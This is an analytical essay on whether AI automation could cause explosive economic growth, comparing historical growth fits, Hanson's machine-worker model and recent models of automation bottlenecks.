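Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data going back to 10,000 BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that doubling the economy multiplies its yearly gain by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which is similar to the factor of 2^1.55 in Roodman's model.

Ordinary growth theory can explain such a curve if technology depends on investment. Suppose an economy produces 1 unit a year from 1 unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. If people invest the same shares of this larger output, each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Economists usually avoid this acceleration in their models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate. Roodman argues that steady growth is therefore harder to explain than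 accelerating growth.

Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years, for infinite output, and makes it almost certain that growth eventually explodes. Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model produced a collapse instead of an explosion.

Roodman found two weaknesses when he tested his model. When he fitted it to data through 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the data included earlier industrial growth. He concludes that the 19th century broke with what came before, as Hanson's account would suggest. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The fitted curve has world product reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would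 have required about 11% growth a year from 2019. Both Roodman's curve and Hanson's preferred fit wrongly predicted that growth would be speeding up by now.

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the older data can support either account. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he traces widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He finds very little evidence that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution, and thinks a one-time change in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well. If he is right, there is less reason to expect another growth explosion.

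Weak data affects Hanson's numbers unevenly. Population grew about 400-fold over the hunting era, or nearly nine doublings, so a twofold error in the population estimate for 10,000 BC would change the average doubling time by only about a tenth. But two or three data points cannot show that growth was steady. The average would be the same if hunting populations had stayed flat for a million years and then surged.

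Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data when he replied to Garfinkel. He noted that a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 could decide whether growth seems to speed up after that date. But he said discarding such figures barely changed his view on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in separate jumps, and he already found a smooth curve with random shocks the simpler explanation. Three exponentials have more adjustable parameters, so they should fit better even if they are wrong, but he thought they fitted the more reliable data after 1500 terribly. He suspected people take separate jumps seriously mainly because of folklore about revolutions.

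The point about parameters is strong, because Hanson's preferred fit needs eight (three growth rates, three starting levels and two values of a) and Roodman's needs four. The complaint about the years after 1500 applies better to plain exponentials than to Hanson's fit, in which growth rises gradually for centuries. But the extra parameter that allows this gradual rise also produced the forecast of 5.8% growth in 2025.

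### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson used this record in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which later became a book. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson argued that past transitions had spread across whole economies, so he expected the next one to do the same, with no single project getting far ahead. In his Spectrum essay from the same year, he supported this view by arguing that most improvements come from the many people who build and use things, not from research labs, and that a system with many parts tends to improve smoothly.

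Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to improve itself has no precedent in the historical record. Farming and industry changed what people could do, but the human brain stayed much the same. A self-improving AI would also change the mind doing the inventing, so averages from earlier transitions might not help predict its effects. This objection also undermines the growth forecast, because if the earlier transitions are the wrong comparison, they give no reason to expect a doubling time of weeks.

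Even if world totals are the right comparison, they cannot show who gained from each transition. By Hanson's account, a few of the world's four million hunters began to farm, and their communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of humanity. A small group can therefore come to dominate through an economic transition. But these were entire communities growing over many generations, which is very different from one laboratory pulling ahead within weeks.

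In comments on Garfinkel's work, Christiano described a possibility between the two positions, in which world growth may seem to jump when a small, fast-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to affect the total. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the total and, a year or two later, about ten points. He thought this would probably still be too gradual to count as a fast takeoff.

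## Models of machines that replace workers, and the explosive growth debate

In his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson suggested that machines that can do most human jobs could raise returns on nearly every kind of capital. In June 1998, he had not named any technology that could do this.

Hanson settled on machines that replace workers partly by ruling out other technologies. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transportation and construction each accounted for a small percentage of the economy, so even a large advance in one of them would barely change the total. Advanced nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing capital cheaper, which was less than 10% of US output. Wages, however, made up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson thought much of the remaining third was also an indirect cost of labor, since company profits largely reflect work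 that entrepreneurs did earlier. A machine that replaced workers would therefore improve an input that nearly every business buys.

The essay gives three reasons why growth would speed up. Factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. Hanson thought this alone could double or quadruple growth. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a worker would start to fall that fast too. And a bigger computer industry would improve its products more quickly.

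### How the 1998 model works

Hanson had already put most of this into equations in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. With his example values, output Y is

Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

where L is labor, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The exponent on labor is far below two thirds because Hanson counts education and training as part of K. Doubling all three inputs raises output only 1.7 times, a cautious choice, since many growth models have output at least doubling.

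Machines can help human workers or compete with them. Cheap mass-produced cars raised the pay of car designers, because good design became more valuable, but cut the pay of stable hands. In the model, ordinary computers help workers, as mass production helped car designers. Machine workers compete directly with people, so total labor, L, is the sum of human and machine labor.

While machine workers are too expensive to buy, wages rise in step with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, firms buy machine workers until one more earns the same as one more ordinary computer. A human then can't earn more than a machine doing the same job, and wages fall as fast as computer prices, which in Hanson's example halve every two years.

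Steady growth in either period follows from one formula:

growth = (t + h·n + m·c) / (0.5 − m)

Here t is the growth rate of general technology (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computer prices fall (34.7% a year when they halve every two years). The exponents are h for human labor and m for computers of all kinds, including machine workers. Before machine workers arrive, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, so growth is (1% + 0.375% + 0.69%) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year. Afterwards h is zero and m is 0.27, so growth is (1% + 9.4%) / 0.23 = 45% a year.

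| Who does the work | Computer prices halve every | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 years | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines | 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines, except a fifth of labor's contribution | 2 years | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines | 4 years | 25% | 34 months |
| Machines | Never | 4.3% | 16 years |

Hanson calculated the first three rows, and the last two apply his formula to slower falls in computer prices. The rates compound continuously, so a 45% growth rate makes the economy 57% larger after a year.

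The last row shows that if computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy run entirely by machine workers would grow no faster than the one Hanson started with. Replacing workers produces explosive growth in this model because it raises the share of the production formula affected by falling computer prices from 2% to 27%. The forecast therefore depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years, long after computers have become most of the workforce.

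The model also conveniently assumes that firms can produce any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out. At 45% growth, the stock of machine workers would have to grow by about 80% a year, which would require building new chip factories and power stations.

Some of Hanson's other assumptions make growth slower. For example, he assumes that general technology improves no faster when the economy booms. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, machines need to take over only about 4% of labor's contribution before the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. With slightly more automation, growth never settles at a steady rate and keeps accelerating. A result this sensitive is hard to believe as a forecast, and Hanson kept it out of his main estimate.

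The model supplies what was missing from the June paper. Under the June paper's supply equation, investors facing 45% growth would demand a return of about 47% a year. Ordinary capital could earn that return because factories and roads would be scarce relative to the many machine workers. Together, the two papers' equations imply that people would invest about three quarters of output, compared with about two fifths before.

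### Wages and the speed of the change

Machines had been taking over jobs for centuries without causing explosive growth, so Hanson needed to explain why the next stage would be different. In the Spectrum essay, he pictures jobs as a landscape and machine ability as a rising ocean that has so far flooded only the low ground. If a great many human jobs lie on a plateau, a small further rise would flood most of them at once.

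In a version of the 1998 model with many types of job, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22% a year and that, when jobs are ranked by humans' advantage over computers, the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. After the four years, output per person would be 2.25 times as high as before, but wages would be a quarter lower.

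People who owned a constant share of the world's capital would get richer as fast as the economy grew, but those who lived on wages alone might not earn enough to survive. The exception would be people doing work that customers want a human to do, such as serving or entertaining the rich. If a fifth of labor's contribution stayed human for that reason, wages would keep rising with the economy, and output would still double every 27 months.

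Hanson expected readers to find such growth preposterous, so he pointed to his history of growth, which at the time gave a median forecast of an economy doubling every one or two years from around 2025. That has not happened, which removes the independent support he offered for the machine model. It doesn't refute the model itself, which doesn't predict when machine workers will become cheap.

### Workers that investment can produce

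More recent arguments for explosive growth rely less on computer prices. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, argues from population. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then, as families grew richer, they began to have fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating. Machine workers would restore the feedback because people could use the extra output to build more of them. The fall in family size also explains why Roodman's curve overestimates recent growth.

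Ideas also get harder to find, which works against acceleration. Davidson estimates what would overcome this in a model where capital and labor produce both goods and research. If α is capital's exponent in making goods and β its exponent in research, growth accelerates without limit when β/(1 − α) exceeds 3. With both exponents at 0.4, roughly capital's share of income today, the ratio is 0.67. It reaches 3 when both are 0.75. AI would therefore have to take over much, but not all, of the work people now do in production and research.

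Hanson's machine paper is one of three that Davidson studied most closely, and it inspired the most conservative model in Davidson's report. When machines replace all labor, growth in that model rises to a new steady rate, while in all the others it keeps accelerating with plausible parameter values. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that growth explodes if it does.

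Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, are more confident, and give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100. They cite Hanson's early numerical estimate, but give his 45% as 40%. In one calculation they drop the assumption his result depends on most, by holding technology and the price of hardware constant. They find that growth still exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output people invest. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from hardware prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs, so an investment rate of 20% would be enough.

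This seems to contradict the last row of the table above, where constant computer prices mean 4.3% growth. The difference comes from returns to scale. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, doubling all workers and capital doubles output, so machines that build more machines can sustain growth by themselves. In Hanson's model, each round of building adds proportionally less. Copying a factory along with its workers ought to double what it makes, which favors Erdil and Besiroglu, at least until land or energy runs short. When Hanson raises the exponents by a fifth, the doubling time falls below six months, which brings his results much closer to theirs. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that delays of a few years in building AI workers reduce growth only slightly, so instant production seems to be the less important of Hanson's two assumptions.

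The $15,000 AI worker is the weakest part of the calculation. It would need software as efficient as the brain, and it would have to replace the average American worker, who often has to lift, drive or repair things.

### Weak links

Hanson's June paper had warned that slow-improving inputs could hold back the whole economy, yet in his machine model a fifth of labor can stay human with little harm to growth. This result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one job can make up for another. At an elasticity of zero, extra work on one task is useless without matching work on the others. Hanson assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so the scarce human jobs keep a fixed share of income however abundant everything else becomes, and they can never halt growth.

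When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, tasks that improve slowly can limit growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, gave a formula for this limit. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, total output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

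| Elasticity σ | Infinitely productive software (2% of output) | Infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. The history of computers is part of the case for a low value. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers still account for less than 5% of US income, because their prices have fallen faster than their use has grown. With an elasticity of 1, the fall in prices would not have reduced their share.

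If 5% of tasks could never be automated and machines became infinitely good at the rest, output could rise to at most about 3.6 times its original level under the same formula. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking the machines' work will remain a human task, even if it is only 1% of the total. At 1%, output could rise about sevenfold.

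These ceilings still allow several years of explosive growth. At 30% a year, an economy takes almost five years to reach 3.6 times its original size and more than seven to reach seven times. Weak links of this size would rule out decades of explosive growth, but a shorter burst could still transform the world.

### Six years or several decades

Jones and Tonetti use history to gauge the pace of automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate when machines took over each one, a method they call heroic. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost, because most of the gain came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improved faster. The gap was 3.6 percentage points a year in private business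 as a whole and 9.5 points in the computer industry. These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1.

In the simulations, if the private-business pace continues, growth of income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration. If the computer-industry pace continues, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a human. The paper is a draft and its numbers are still changing. Jones's slides from May 2026 show 13% growth in the fast case instead of nearly 10%.

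Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. They agree that bottlenecks exist but find that these don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also explodes once machines can do every task, so the two papers differ mostly on how soon the bottlenecks will disappear.

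One reason is that they model research differently. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so whatever slows hospitals and building sites slows research just as much, and software research can't speed up on its own. Davidson and colleagues divide research into connected sectors. Better software speeds up research in other fields, and the extra output funds still more research. This is why software can matter so much in their model, even though infinitely productive software adds only 1 or 2% to output in the table above, which leaves out any effect on new ideas.

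The network is the more realistic picture of research, since software has advanced faster than nursing. But the six-year figure assumes the hardest step, the full automation of software research, and depends on other fields being able to use the results. Trammell and Korinek reviewed earlier models and concluded that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not be.

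The other reason is that the papers use different evidence for the speed of automation. Davidson and colleagues use recent trends in AI, while Jones and Tonetti use seven decades of data on machines that mostly did one thing each. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the older record is a poor guide to systems that can learn almost any task, and that it ends too early to show their effect. The post predicts robots able to do general human labor by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that once no essential task needs a person, slow human improvement stops limiting growth, however low the elasticity. This is also true in Jones and Tonetti's model. The growth prediction therefore depends on the forecast about robots, which is much bolder than the post's evidence, mainly benchmarks of cognitive work.

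### What the economy shows so far

World output is still growing by less than 3% a year, with no sign of an explosion. Economists who estimate AI's near-term effects from the tasks it can already do expect small gains. Daron Acemoglu's upper bound is a 0.66% gain in productivity over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is ten times as much but still far from explosive growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also predicts that rapid progress in AI will have a fairly modest effect on total growth for years.

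Capital's share of income is a more direct sign of whether machines are replacing labor. In Jones and Tonetti's data for US private business, it was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. If it kept rising at its average pace since 2000, it would reach Davidson's threshold of 75% early in the next century. All these models predict a rising share, but the recent increase is far too small to distinguish between them.

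Growth figures can't yet show whether the long run will bring explosive growth or near-stagnation. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths to these two outcomes look the same for 75 years. Their faster simulation is easier to check because growth starts above 4% in 2020 and exceeds 6% by 2030. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. If it is still growing at that rate in 2030, machines across the economy will not have been improving at the pace of the computer industry.
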